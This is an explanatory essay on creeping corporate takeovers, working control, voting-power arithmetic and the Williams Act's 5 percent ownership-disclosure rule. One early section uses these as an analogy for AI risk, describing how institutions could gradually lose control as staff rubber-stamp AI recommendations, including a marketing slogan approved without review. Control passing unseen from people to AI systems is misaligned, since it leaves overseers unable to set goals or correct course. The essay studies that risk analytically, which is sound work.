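# Creeping takeovers and ownership-disclosure rules as a model for unseen shifts of control to AI

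## How control of a company can change before its operations do

In a creeping takeover, a buyer gradually gains control of a company through share purchases that individually attract little attention. Unlike a bidder who makes a public offer for shareholders to accept or refuse, the buyer announces nothing at the start. The company goes on making and selling the same things while the buyer gains the power to decide its future. Legislatures, regulators and company boards have spent more than half a century building defences against this, including rules that make large shareholders identify themselves. Those rules are relevant beyond company law because control over an institution might pass to AI systems just as gradually, as its staff adopt machine recommendations one decision at a time until they decide little themselves.

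### Shares, votes and the board

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on money (dividends, and part of whatever remains if the company closes), but a holder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the money. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, each share carries one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, provides otherwise. (Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its statute is the usual reference.) Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's ten carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. The founder then owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of its 190 votes, so the other holders cannot outvote the founder.

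The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* makes a company's board responsible for managing the business or directing the people who do. Every director must be a natural person, so other companies and computer programs cannot serve on the board. The board usually appoints the chief executive and the other senior officers, who run the company from day to day. A shareholder who dislikes a product or a factory closure cannot order a change, however large their holding. But shareholders can replace the directors, who can replace the managers, who can change the product. Control of a company is the power to decide what it does, whether or not anyone is using that power, and in most cases it belongs to whoever can choose the directors.

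Shareholders usually elect the board at the annual meeting. Only people who hold shares on the record date, which the board sets between 10 and 60 days beforehand, can vote there. If a company lets 30 days pass after the appointed date without holding the meeting, any shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order one. Under the Delaware Code's default rules, holders of a majority of the shares must attend or send someone to vote for them, and candidates need only a plurality, so those with the most votes take the seats even if they fall short of half. An unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Many companies have adopted stricter rules. According to The Corporate Governance Advisor (2026), nearly 66 percent of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American firms, require some form of majority vote, though only in elections without rival candidates.

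Most shareholders vote by proxy instead of attending shareholder meetings. *Spotlight on Proxy Matters* (2012), a guide for investors from the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, defines a proxy as a written authorisation for one person to act on another's behalf. The person authorised is often one of the company's own managers, who must vote as the shareholder instructs. Before the meeting, the company files a proxy statement with information for voters, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. The board's candidates usually run unopposed. A shareholder who wants different directors must put up rival candidates and ask the other shareholders for their proxies, in a campaign called a proxy contest.

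### From 1 to 30 percent

Example Co is an invented American company with 100 million shares at $100 each, which makes it worth $10 billion. Each share has one vote, all nine directors stand for election every year, and no shareholder has more than 2 percent. A buyer who owns 1 percent wants control.

One way to gain control of a company is a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares from all shareholders at a stated price, usually above the market price, within a limited time. At $130 a share, an offer for all the shares the buyer does not already own would cost about $12.9 billion. Everyone would know about the offer on the first day. The board could argue against it, another bidder could offer more, and shareholders could refuse to sell unless the price rose.

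The buyer can build its stake quietly by buying shares on the stock exchange from whoever is selling. To reach 30 percent in two years, it needs another 29 million shares, or about 1.2 million a month. These would cost $2.9 billion if the price stayed the same, though steady buying on that scale would probably push it up. The SEC tells investors that shareholders who are unhappy with a company have two ways to show it, by voting or by selling. Those who sell to the buyer also give it their future votes, usually without knowing that it exists. The buyer pays these shareholders, not Example Co, so the purchases themselves give the company's managers no reason to do anything differently.

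Let the buyer be a private investor who acts alone and buys only ordinary shares. (Fund managers often have to publish lists of their holdings too, and large purchases can need antitrust clearance, which the authorities handle in confidence.) At a steady pace, the two years look like this:

| Time | Buyer's stake | What outsiders can see | Position among the shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | Share prices and trading volumes, without names | One holder among many |
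| Month 1 | Passes 2% | The same | Largest holder |
| Month 4 | Passes 5% | Soon afterwards, a public report with the buyer's name, stake and stated purpose | At least 2.5 times the next largest |
| Month 8 | Passes 10% | Updated reports as the stake grows, and whatever the press makes of them | At least 5 times the next largest |
| Month 16 | Passes 20% | Further updates, and any demands the buyer chooses to publish | At least 10 times the next largest |
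| Month 24 | 30% | Further updates; before the annual meeting, the company's proxy statement and the buyer's own if there is a contest | At least 15 times the next largest |

The buyer's name first becomes public under the American rule that anyone holding more than 5 percent of a company's shares must report it. By then the buyer has been the largest shareholder for more than two months. Example Co's own results reveal even less, because its products, staff numbers and profits stay the same. An analyst who followed only those would see nothing unusual for eight quarters.

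The buyer would now probably, though not certainly, win a board election. At the next annual meeting, the buyer can nominate nine candidates and start with 30 million votes, while no other holder has more than 2 million and many will not vote. Lawyers use the term "working control" for control that someone has in practice with less than half the votes because the other holders are scattered or do not vote. Judges disagree about when to recognise it. *How To Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) describes one school in the Delaware courts that regularly dismissed claims of control by a minority holder at an early stage, and another that was more willing to find control when it considered several sources of influence together.

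The buyer has less power between elections. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of all the voting shares can remove directors at any time, with or without cause, but at Example Co that takes more than 50 million votes, so the buyer would need more than 20 million from other shareholders. A staggered board would slow the buyer further. Its directors typically form three classes with three-year terms, and only one class stands for election each year. The buyer could win only three of the nine seats at the first meeting and would have to win again a year later to gain a majority, which is why *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a law review article on Delaware boards, ranks the staggered board among the strongest takeover defences. Shareholders can normally remove directors on such a board only for cause.

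If the buyer reaches 30 percent and uses its stake only to vote for the nine sitting directors, control may still have changed hands. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, part of the American rules on foreign investment, defines control as a power "whether or not exercised", which a "dominant minority" of the votes can confer as well as a majority. This definition is practical because directors who know that one shareholder can probably replace them have reason to ask what that shareholder wants. They may change course before anybody votes, or carry on as before for years. An observer who waits for new products or lost jobs will notice only when the buyer uses its control, and by then the other shareholders have missed the chance to bargain over who holds it.

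### Three legal responses

Lawmakers and company lawyers have developed three kinds of response. Disclosure rules make the buyer report a stake above a set size, so that the board and the other shareholders know who is collecting votes. Mandatory-bid rules require a buyer who passes a set stake to offer to buy out the other shareholders, so that they can leave at a fair price when control changes hands. Poison pills let the board dilute any holder who passes a set stake without its consent, so that the buyer has to negotiate. All three are triggered by the percentage of shares held, without any need to show that the buyer has harmed the company or intends to.

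### The similar worry about AI

Some writers on AI risk worry about the same order of events, in which people lose control of an institution first and see the damage later. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but would not come about by themselves. An organisation can therefore lose control by failing to reach its goals or by ceasing to choose them. Neither has to cause immediate harm. A thermostat can break without anyone freezing, and a driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive safely. Control also depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company that loses one truck can still deliver the goods, and its daily work can run smoothly after it has stopped choosing its own strategy. Chin and colleagues see that danger in organisations that take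 their strategic plans from AI systems, where the stated objectives may drift away from what the members value although no single decision is clearly wrong. They draw on the gradual-disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which many such small and locally sensible delegations could add up until humanity can no longer steer its own economy, culture and states.

This is a conceptual paper, and its cases illustrate ways of losing control but are not evidence of how common they are. One case resembles the problem at Example Co. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler that it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues write that, according to the company's internal investigation, staff had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to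 rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people reportedly handled the promotion in a four-stage approval process, and some of them signed off without opening the attachments. They could have stopped the campaign but did not, and this came to light only after public outrage and a boycott. It is uncertain how much the careless approvals mattered, because someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

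Chin and colleagues define control more strictly than company lawyers do in one respect. They treat being in control as an active state, so they count what a system will do in operation, not what it can do. For example, a heating system may have enough power for a blizzard, but its owner has set it never to run at full strength. When a blizzard comes, the building gets cold, and by their definition the owner has lost control of the temperature. A company lawyer would answer that the owner could have changed the setting at any time. The lawyer's view is the better guide for a shareholder with 30 percent, because unused votes keep their full force. It is less reliable for a committee that has approved machine recommendations for years, because the committee keeps its formal power to refuse but its members may have lost the skill to tell when they should.

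## How a minority of the votes can decide

The buyer would probably win at Example Co, but the holders of the other 70 percent of the votes could still defeat it by uniting behind rival candidates. Shareholders in large companies seldom do this. Lawyers and economists have tried since the 1920s to work out how small a stake can be and still control a company.

### Who controlled the largest American companies

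The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means gave the best-known answer in their book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). The book borrowed heavily from *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931), where Means sorted the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who had the actual power to choose the board or most of it. The table combines his figures for wealth with the book's counts, as *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) gives them. Some counts include halves because Means split companies under joint control between two classes.

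| Class | Basis of control at the end of 1929 | Companies | Share of combined wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | A small group owned about 80 percent of the stock or more | 12 | 4% |
| Majority control | A small group owned more than half | 10 | 2% |
| Legal device | A majority of the votes with little of the investment | 41 | 22% |
| Minority control | A stake below half but large enough to dominate | 46½ | 14% |
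| Management control | No stake large enough to dominate | 88½ | 58% |
| Receivership | A receiver ran the company | 2 | Negligible |

The most common legal device was the pyramid, in which one company owns a controlling stake in a second, which owns one in a third, and so on. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railroads with more than $2 billion of assets by investing less than $20 million.

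Minority control, the working control that the buyer has at Example Co., has no such legal guarantee. According to Means, it rests on the holder's ability to collect enough proxies from scattered owners to make up a majority, while nobody else has a stake big enough to do the same.

Under management control, no shareholder has even that starting block. The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder had 0.34 percent of its stock in 1929, and the top 20 together had 2.7 percent. A shareholder that small could ignore the election or sign a proxy for a committee picked by the managers, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. The closest parallel Means found was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals who select the next pope. Shareholders could still remove managers, as a group of them did in 1929 at the Childs restaurant chain, where management had allegedly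 made itself unpopular by trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

The count of 88½ management-controlled companies is less certain than it looks. Means drew the line between minority and management control at roughly 20 percent of the votes, and he admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses. Cheffins and Bank point out that only 21 companies were classified directly, because no shareholder held that many votes. For the others, Berle and Means either presumed that the managers were in control or traced control to a second company run by its own managers.

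Later researchers got very different totals, as Cheffins and Bank recount. In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee, set up by Congress and the President to study economic power, found a centre of control in 139 of the 200 largest companies. The economist Robert Gordon re-examined its evidence in 1945. He removed 24 companies, most of them majority-owned subsidiaries, and concluded that a small, compact group probably controlled less than a third of the rest through share ownership. Many of the committee's dominant groups held under 30 percent, often divided among several families or companies, and Gordon doubted that such holders amounted to one controller. The ownership figures could not settle this because they did not show whether the holders would vote together.

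The American pattern is also unusual. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) examined the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich economies, using data mainly from 1995 and 1996. It traced ownership up to a family, a state or some other final holder. When control required more than 20 percent of the votes, only 36 percent of the companies were widely held, meaning that they had no controlling shareholder. Families controlled 30 percent and states 18 percent. All 20 British companies were widely held, as were 18 of the Japanese and 16 of the American ones, but hardly any of those in Argentina, Greece or Austria were. With a 10 percent cut-off, only 24 percent of all the companies were widely held.

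La Porta and colleagues suggest that founders keep their blocks where the law protects small shareholders poorly, because the next controller could exploit a founder who lost control. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. In a later study, *Corporate Control around the World*, Aminadav and Papaioannou also found that large blocks are common, though less so in common-law countries.

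Ownership of American shares has meanwhile shifted from individuals towards pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions. A fund manager can vote the shares of thousands of savers as one block, so a company may have millions of ultimate investors but only a few large voters.

### What turnout does for a block

Suppose two sets of candidates compete for the board. Let *T* be the fraction of all votes that shareholders cast, and *b* the fraction that belongs to one block, whose owner always votes. The winner needs just over half the votes cast, or *T*/2. The block supplies *b* of these and needs *T*/2 − *b* from the other voters, who cast *T* − *b* between them. The block therefore wins if its share of the other votes exceeds

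(*T*/2 − *b*) / (*T* − *b*).

At 75 percent turnout, a 20 percent block needs 17.5 of the 55 points that the others cast, or 31.8 percent.

| Block | Needed at 100% turnout | At 75% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| 15% | 41.2% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 16.7% | One vote |

Low turnout helps a shareholder with a block of shares, and it helps large blocks most. At 60 percent turnout, a 30 percent holder has half the votes cast and needs only one more for a majority. (Many takeover codes require a mandatory bid at or near 30 percent.) A 5 percent holder gains little from low turnout and still has to persuade almost half of the other voters.

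Means describes a contest that shows the use and the limits of this formula. John D. Rockefeller Jr., with his family and their charities, held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana and had controlled it for years. He asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and would not let him use the company's proxy machinery for the 1929 election of directors, so Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense. The board supported Stewart, who sought the backing of the 16,000 employees who owned stock. The company declared a 50 percent stock dividend during the fight. Four days before the vote, both sides reportedly claimed to be ahead.

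Rockefeller won by 5,519,210 votes to 2,954,986. Turnout was about 91 percent, so he needed 40.6 percent of the votes that were not his own. He got about 58.5 percent of them, enough to win even if his own shares had not been counted. His money and reputation must have won him many of those votes, and Means wondered whether a less prestigious owner could have kept control with 15 percent. As Laster notes, Berle and Means nevertheless took 15 percent as the likely lower limit for control without the managers' support, although one election won by a Rockefeller is weak evidence for that limit.

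### The odds if shareholders decide separately

The turnout formula gives the number of votes a block needs but not its chance of getting them. Estimating that chance requires an assumption about how the other shareholders behave. The simplest is that they all vote, each independently and with an equal chance of voting either way.

Count a holder's stake as positive if they vote with the block and negative if they vote against it. A holder with stake *w* then contributes +*w* or −*w*, which averages zero and has a variance of *w*². Because the holders decide independently, their variances add up. Call the total *H*, the sum of the squared stakes of everyone outside the block. If there are many holders and none is very large, their net vote roughly follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of √*H*. The block loses only when the net vote against it is larger than *b*, so it wins with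 probability

Φ(*b*/√*H*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given number of standard deviations from its mean.

If one shareholder has 5 percent of the votes, and 1,900 others have 0.05 percent each and vote by independent coin toss, the small holders' votes nearly cancel out. The large shareholder only has to outweigh the margin that remains. *H*, the sum of the small holders' squared stakes, is 1,900 × 0.0005², or 0.000475. Its square root, about 0.0218, is the standard deviation of that margin. The 5 percent block is 2.29 times as large, so the large shareholder gets the result it wants in about 98.9 percent of ballots.

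Game theorists measure the same effect with the Banzhaf index, the proportion of all possible voting patterns in which a holder could change the result by switching sides. The index is about 97.8 percent for the 5 percent block and about 0.13 percent for each small holder. The block has 100 times as many shares as a small holder but more than 700 times the chance of deciding the vote. Leech (1988), in *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies*, calculated this index and another for a sample of real companies and found voting power more concentrated than ownership in every one.

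Since the answer depends on *H* as well as *b*, a fixed cut-off will misjudge some companies. In *The Separation of Corporate Ownership and Control*, Leech (1984) argued that Berle and Means's fixed cut-off was too high and ignored how widely the remaining shares were spread, and that their classification of 16 companies as management-controlled was invalid. In the published version, *Corporate Ownership and Control*, Leech (1987) again derived a different cut-off for each company, but applying it directly left all 16 classifications unchanged. He still doubted them because several large shareholders in these companies could have formed a controlling coalition.

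### When shareholders move together

Real shareholders have reasons to lean the same way. They read the same results and news, many follow the same proxy advisers (firms that recommend how to vote), and many support the board by habit. With so many holders, even a small shared leaning can decide the outcome, even if they vote independently. If each of the 1,900 holders backs the block with a probability of 45 percent instead of 50, the block's chance of winning falls from 98.9 percent to about 2 percent.

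The Shapley-Shubik index, which Leech also applied to British companies, gives a much lower estimate of a block's power. It is based on shareholders joining a coalition in random order, and measures how often a given holder turns the coalition from a minority into a majority. The mathematicians John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley worked out the index for a few large players facing an "ocean" of tiny ones. If there is a single block with a share *b* of the votes, the small holders' votes already in the coalition when it joins are equally likely to total anything from zero to 1 − *b*. The block tips the balance if that total lies between ½ − *b* and ½, a range of width *b*, so the power of any block below half is *b*/(1 − *b*). For a 5 percent block that is 5.3 percent, against 97.8 percent on the Banzhaf index.

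The gap comes from different assumptions about how correlated the small holders' votes are. The random order is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the small holders share one level of support for the block, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Most real companies probably lie between these extremes. The middle column below assumes that the shared level of support averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. All three cases assume that everyone votes and that each small holder has 0.05 percent of the votes.

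| Block | Chance of winning if holders decide independently | With shared swings of ten points | If any level of support is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | About 60% | 52.6% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | About 89% | 62.5% |
| 30% | Over 99.9% | About 98% | 71.4% |

A 5 percent block appears almost certain to win in the first column, but its chances are barely better than even in the other two. The 30 percent block has a clear advantage in all three columns, though that advantage is smaller than the table shows if the other shareholders start out hostile.

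Large funds weaken a small block even when every shareholder decides independently. If three funds hold 8 percent each and the rest of the shares are in holdings of 0.05 percent, the 5 percent block wins only about 52 percent of votes. Three funds can't split evenly, so when most of them oppose the block, they add a net of at least 8 points against it, which usually outweighs its 5.

Researchers have therefore had to choose their own cut-offs, which vary widely. Means used about 20 percent. Among the later American studies that Cheffins and Bank survey, Robert Larner's used 10 percent and Edward Herman's used 5. La Porta and colleagues reported results at both 20 and 10 percent. Under the 20 percent cut-off, they had to class Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company, as widely held, although they thought its founder, Peter Munk, evidently controlled it. Munk was Barrick's chairman and chief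 executive, and he controlled a holding company with 16.3 percent of the votes.

The stake needed for control varies, so a shareholder can gain control without increasing its own. Suppose one shareholder has 20 percent of a company and a hostile rival has 18 percent. If the rival sells its shares to thousands of small investors, the first shareholder may gain working control.

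## The five percent reporting rule of the Williams Act

Shareholders can only judge whether a company has a controller if they know who holds its shares. In the early 1960s, Section 16(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required anyone with 10 percent of a company to report the size of the holding, but not how they had paid for it or what they planned to do with it. The Williams Act of 1968, named after Senator Harrison Williams of New Jersey, added both requirements. Since 1970, these requirements have applied to anyone who acquires more than 5 percent.

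### Cash offers and quiet purchases

Before the 1960s, most fights for control of American companies were proxy contests. According to the SEC Historical Society, the conglomerates of that decade, which collected unrelated businesses, came to prefer a faster method. They quietly bought a large block of shares, then made a surprise tender offer for cash. The SEC's chairman, Cohen (1966), told company secretaries that cash bids for companies on the two main New York exchanges had risen from 8 in 1960 to 44 in 1965, and their total value from less than $200 million to almost $1 billion.

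Before the Williams Act, a bidder that paid cash for shares did not even have to give its name. Other methods required disclosure: a bidder that offered its own shares had to publish a prospectus, and both sides in a proxy contest had to file their material with the SEC. Manne (1967), replying to SEC chairman Cohen in *Cash Tender Offers for Shares*, also called cash offers the least regulated way to take over a company. Cohen described a small manufacturer whose shareholders had no means of comparing five competing proposals, one of them from a company set up for the purpose by people who stayed anonymous.

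Purchases on the stock exchange were harder still to see. In his testimony in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Takeover Bids* (1968), Cohen warned that a buyer could gain power over a company's management "without the other stockholders even becoming aware of this development". In private sales of controlling blocks, the seller often promised to have most of the directors resign and let the buyer name their successors, and the other shareholders normally heard about it afterwards. Under the Williams Act, if a buyer who has to report under the Act is to replace a majority of the board without a shareholders' meeting, the company must first send shareholders the information they would have received before an election.

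### A bill against raiders becomes a neutral one

The first version favoured the companies' existing managers. In the letter sent with his draft, Williams (1965) told Cohen that he wanted to protect companies and their stockholders from "corporate raiders". His bill required a bidder to notify the target company 20 days before making an offer to its shareholders. Cohen objected that hostile managers could spend those 20 days organising against the offer while the bidder could not yet make its case. The SEC proposed that bidders instead show their material to the SEC in confidence five days before the offer. The Senate dropped this advance review too, and the final Act let a bidder file its statement on the day it made the offer.

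By then the sponsors were presenting the bill as neutral. Cohen (1967), in *Take-Over Bids*, told New York lawyers that Williams had taken care to ensure the bill would neither encourage nor discourage takeovers. Some people valued takeovers as a way to remove bad managers, and others feared that buyers would break up sound companies for profit. Cohen thought that most bidders just wanted to grow, and that it was not the SEC's role to decide whether they should.

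Cohen argued that shareholders need to know a bidder's plans to judge the price it offers. Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at $5, and a bidder offers $6, planning to close the company and sell its assets for $15 a share. Shareholders who know only the market price may think $6 is generous. They would probably want more if they knew about the plan, so Cohen did not accept that an above-market offer was enough protection.

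The same example contains an argument against disclosure. As Cohen pointed out, nobody can obtain the $15 unless someone carries out the liquidation. If shareholders hear of the plan and hold out for $14.90, the bidder has little reason to look for such companies, and the shares may stay at $5. The people drafting a takeover law in Ontario at the time worried about this and were willing to let a bidder stay anonymous. Cohen accepted that disclosure might discourage some offers but thought it worthwhile anyway. So the bill favored neither managers nor bidders in a given takeover fight, though it may have reduced the number of fights.

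The Senate passed its bill in August 1967, and it became law on 29 July 1968. Less than two years later, the New York Stock Exchange told a Senate subcommittee that the Act had improved disclosure without impeding legitimate takeovers. The exchange had supported the legislation from the start, and its statement gave no figures.

### Why 5 percent?

Williams's first bill set the reporting threshold at 5 percent. *Statement of Donald L. Calvin, Vice President, New York Stock Exchange* (Calvin, 1970) says the main objection was that such a low threshold would burden investors who had no intention of taking control. The 1967 bill raised it to 10 percent, and the Act kept that figure. Section 16(a) already used 10 percent, which may have made it an easy choice.

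The higher threshold let a buyer acquire 8 or 9 percent of a company on the stock exchange without disclosing it. Some buyers did, which was the main reason Congress changed the figure back to 5 percent in 1970. When Williams introduced the new bill, he also pointed out that bidders were targeting large companies more often. The exchange did not oppose the lower figure but suggested limiting it to companies with assets above "(say) $250 million", where 5 percent of the stock would be a substantial sum. It also wanted to exempt the dealers who hold shares to keep trading orderly. Congress applied 5 percent to companies of all sizes.

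These arguments are reasons to raise or lower the threshold, but none of them shows that it should be 5 percent. The buyers who stopped at 9 percent showed that 10 was too high, though a buyer can also stop at 4.9 percent. The burden on ordinary investors is a reason for a higher threshold, but it doesn't determine how much higher. The arithmetic of voting doesn't settle the number either, because the power of a 5 percent block depends heavily on the other shareholders. The figure is best understood as a compromise that catches most serious buyers early without too much paperwork. Other compromises are possible, and British law, for example, sets a lower threshold.

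In 1977, Williams's *Amendment to Title II of S. 305* proposed that the SEC report to Congress within 30 months on whether to reduce or otherwise modify the threshold. The SEC would weigh the benefits to investors against the cost of compliance and people's financial privacy, and consider how often owners avoided reporting by spreading shares across several names. The Securities Industry Association, which represented brokers, favoured keeping the threshold at 5 percent, where it remains.

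The time limit had a clearer rationale. In 1966 the SEC suggested giving buyers on the stock exchange five days to report, because it did not think anyone could come close to acquiring control in that time. The Act gave them ten days. Neither limit stops a buyer from purchasing more shares before the deadline, and researchers have since measured how much buyers do so.

### What a buyer has to report

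The rule applies to beneficial owners, meaning people with the power to vote or sell a share, whoever's name is on the register. A right to buy shares within 60 days usually counts as ownership, and a longer-dated right counts if its holder is not passive. The law treats holders who act together as one person, so four allies with 2 percent each together hold 8 percent and have to report. The total used to calculate a stake's percentage excludes shares the company itself owns.

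At Example Co, which has 100 million shares, the duty begins when the buyer acquires its 5,000,001st share. The buyer then has five business days to file a Schedule 13D with the SEC, which publishes it. If the purchase is on a Monday, the deadline is 10 p.m. Eastern Time the following Monday.

Congress' *Williams Act* (1968) lists what the report must contain:

- the identity and background of the buyer, and of anyone on whose behalf it is buying;
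- the source and amount of the money, including any loans and the names of the parties to them;
- if the buyer wants control, any plans to liquidate the company, sell its assets, merge it or make other major changes;
- the number of shares that the buyer and its associates own or have a right to acquire;
- any contracts or understandings with other people about the company's shares, such as options, guarantees against loss or promises of proxies.

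A private investor spending its own money, with no partners, can make most of these disclosures in a page. Cohen said in 1967 that many bidders could truthfully write "none" under several headings. He expected the answers about financing and side deals to be the revealing ones, because in his experience people hid things there. The Senate's bill let a buyer leave out the details of an ordinary bank loan, but the Federal Reserve objected that the terms of such a loan could matter to shareholders. Under the final Act, the buyer must describe the loan but can ask the SEC to keep the bank's name from the public.

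The buyer's purpose is harder to check than its funding. A shareholder who is undecided at 5 percent may want the whole company at 8. The law therefore requires the buyer to amend its report within two business days of any material change, including a rise or fall of one percentage point in its stake. Example Co's buyer, which adds about 1.2 points a month, would have to amend its report every three or four weeks.

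A buyer who buys slowly enough never has to file a Schedule 13D. The 1968 Act exempted purchases of no more than 2 percent of a company in any 12 months, and the exemption still applies. Starting from 1 percent, Example Co's buyer could reach 30 percent in fourteen and a half years without filing a Schedule 13D. Since the late 1970s, however, such a buyer has had to file a shorter report along the way.

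### The short form for passive holders

That shorter report is Schedule 13G, which asks mainly who the holder is and how much it owns. It answers the objection from the 1960s, because most shareholders with more than 5 percent of a large company are funds that have no wish to run it. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) describes three kinds of holder who can use it:

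- Qualified institutional investors are regulated businesses such as banks, insurers, brokers, mutual funds and pension funds. They must have bought the shares in the ordinary course of business, without the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control.
- Passive investors can be anyone with more than 5 but less than 20 percent who certifies the same lack of purpose and effect.
- Exempt investors have passed 5 percent without making a purchase that the 1968 rule covers. They include founders who acquired all their shares before the company registered them with the SEC, and buyers who stay within 2 percent a year.

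The first two groups lose the short form when they begin trying to influence control. Suppose a fund with 7 percent of Example Co decides to campaign for new directors. It must file a Schedule 13D within five business days of that decision. A cooling-off period runs from the change of purpose until some days after the filing. During this period the fund cannot vote its shares or buy more, which gives other shareholders time to read about its plans before it acts on them. A passive investor whose stake reaches 20 percent must also switch forms, whatever its purpose.

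How much everyone else learns, and how soon, therefore depends on a holder's own account of its intentions. It is also hard to distinguish asking managers questions from putting pressure on them, and SEC staff guidance in February 2025 changed that distinction for large fund managers. The 20 percent limit is a partial safeguard, since ordinary investors who reach it can no longer qualify for lighter disclosure by certifying that they don't seek control. Institutions have no such limit, although they must report sooner once they pass 10 percent.

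### The 2023 amendments

*SEC Adopts Amendments to Rules Governing Schedule 13D and Schedule 13G*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the initial deadline for the full report dated from 1968 and the one for the short form from 1977. The SEC proposed shorter deadlines in February 2022 and adopted them, with changes, on 10 October 2023.

| Report | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
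| First Schedule 13D | 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 5 business days |
| Amendment to Schedule 13D | "Promptly" after a material change | 2 business days |
| First Schedule 13G, passive investor | 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 5 business days |
| First Schedule 13G, institution or exempt investor | 45 days after the end of the calendar year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| First Schedule 13G, institution above 10% | 10 calendar days after the end of the month | 5 business days after the end of the month |

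The amendment takes only one to three trading days away from a buyer seeking control. The old window of ten calendar days usually contained six to eight business days, depending on the weekday of the purchase and counting the extension when a deadline fell on a weekend. Institutions lost much more time. A pension fund that passed 5 percent in early January and stayed there could once wait until the middle of February of the following year to report. It now has to report by the middle of May.

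The new Schedule 13D deadlines took effect on 5 February 2024, and those for Schedule 13G on 30 September 2024. Since 18 December 2024, filers have also had to submit both forms, apart from exhibits, in a machine-readable format. This may matter as much as the new deadlines, because a computer can now compare stakes across thousands of companies without anyone copying numbers out of documents. Williams proposed something close to this in 1977, when he suggested that the SEC tabulate ownership reports and make the results available promptly.

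The SEC did not adopt two of its more ambitious proposals. One would have treated some holders of cash-settled derivatives, contracts that pay out according to a share's price, as owners of the shares. The other would have added to the rules a broader definition of when investors form a group. The SEC published guidance on both subjects instead.

### What happens to a late filer

A shareholder who misses the deadline does not automatically lose its votes. The SEC has to discover the breach and bring a case, which usually ends in a fine. It brings these cases in bursts, and Linklaters' *SEC Publishes Final Amendments to Regulation 13D-G* mentions a sweep against late filers shortly before the 2023 amendments. The company can also sue, but the Supreme Court held in *Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper Corp.* (1975) that a company must show irreparable harm to get an injunction against a late filer, which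 is difficult once the missing report has been filed.

Critics often call these penalties weak because a fine may be smaller than the profit from delay. Suppose Example Co's buyer reports a month late and buys another 1.2 million shares at $100 in the meantime. If news of its stake would have raised the price to $105, the delay saves it about $6 million. If the buyer expects a one-in-four chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $24 million to make the delay unprofitable on average. Even if it is fined, the buyer keeps the shares, which improve its chance of winning the next board election.

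Some other countries suspend the voting rights of shareholders who fail to report their holdings. German law does so for as long as the report is missing. The European Union's Transparency Directive requires member states to make suspension possible, though they can reserve it for the most serious breaches, and in Britain the financial regulator has to ask a court for it. Australia's Takeovers Panel can go further and order the sale of the shares. Losing votes is a more fitting penalty than a fine for a buyer who wants control, because it matters most when an election is close.

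All of these remedies depend on someone noticing the missing report in time. Cohen told the House committee in 1968 that a takeover offer might be over before the SEC finished investigating complaints of fraud.

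## What investors do before they have to report

A Schedule 13D must list the filer's trades over the previous 60 days, so anyone can later reconstruct what the buyer did while its stake was still secret. Researchers have studied thousands of these reports, especially those filed by activists, investors who buy a minority stake to change how a company is run. Most activists add only a little to their stakes during the disclosure window, the time between crossing 5 percent and the deadline for the report, but a few end up with far more.

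### How much activists buy

*Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) examines about 2,000 reports that activist hedge funds filed between 1994 and 2007, when the deadline was ten days. The funds tended to use the time they had, with about 45 percent reporting between the eighth and the tenth day and only 16.5 percent within three days. Yet the median stake they disclosed was just 6.3 percent. Three quarters of the funds held 8.8 percent or less, but one in 20 held at least 21.2 percent.

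Funds that waited longer to file did not report larger stakes. The median stake was 7.4 percent for funds that filed within a day of crossing 5 percent and 6.2 percent for those that took eight to ten days. Trading volume was about 400 percent above normal on the day of the crossing, which led Bebchuk and colleagues to infer that funds do most of their extra buying on that day and the next. A fund may wait just below 5 percent until it finds someone with a large block to sell. But volume figures do not identify the buyers, some of whom may have been other investors.

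The SEC's staff avoided this problem by using the trades listed in the reports. Their analysis for the 2023 amendments (Federal Register, 2023) covers 2,370 filings from 2011 to 2021 by investors who had mostly bought on the open market. Of these investors, 80 percent had finished buying by the new deadline, five business days after crossing the reporting threshold. Only 3 percent still had more than a tenth of their eventual stake to buy, and 1 percent had more than a quarter.

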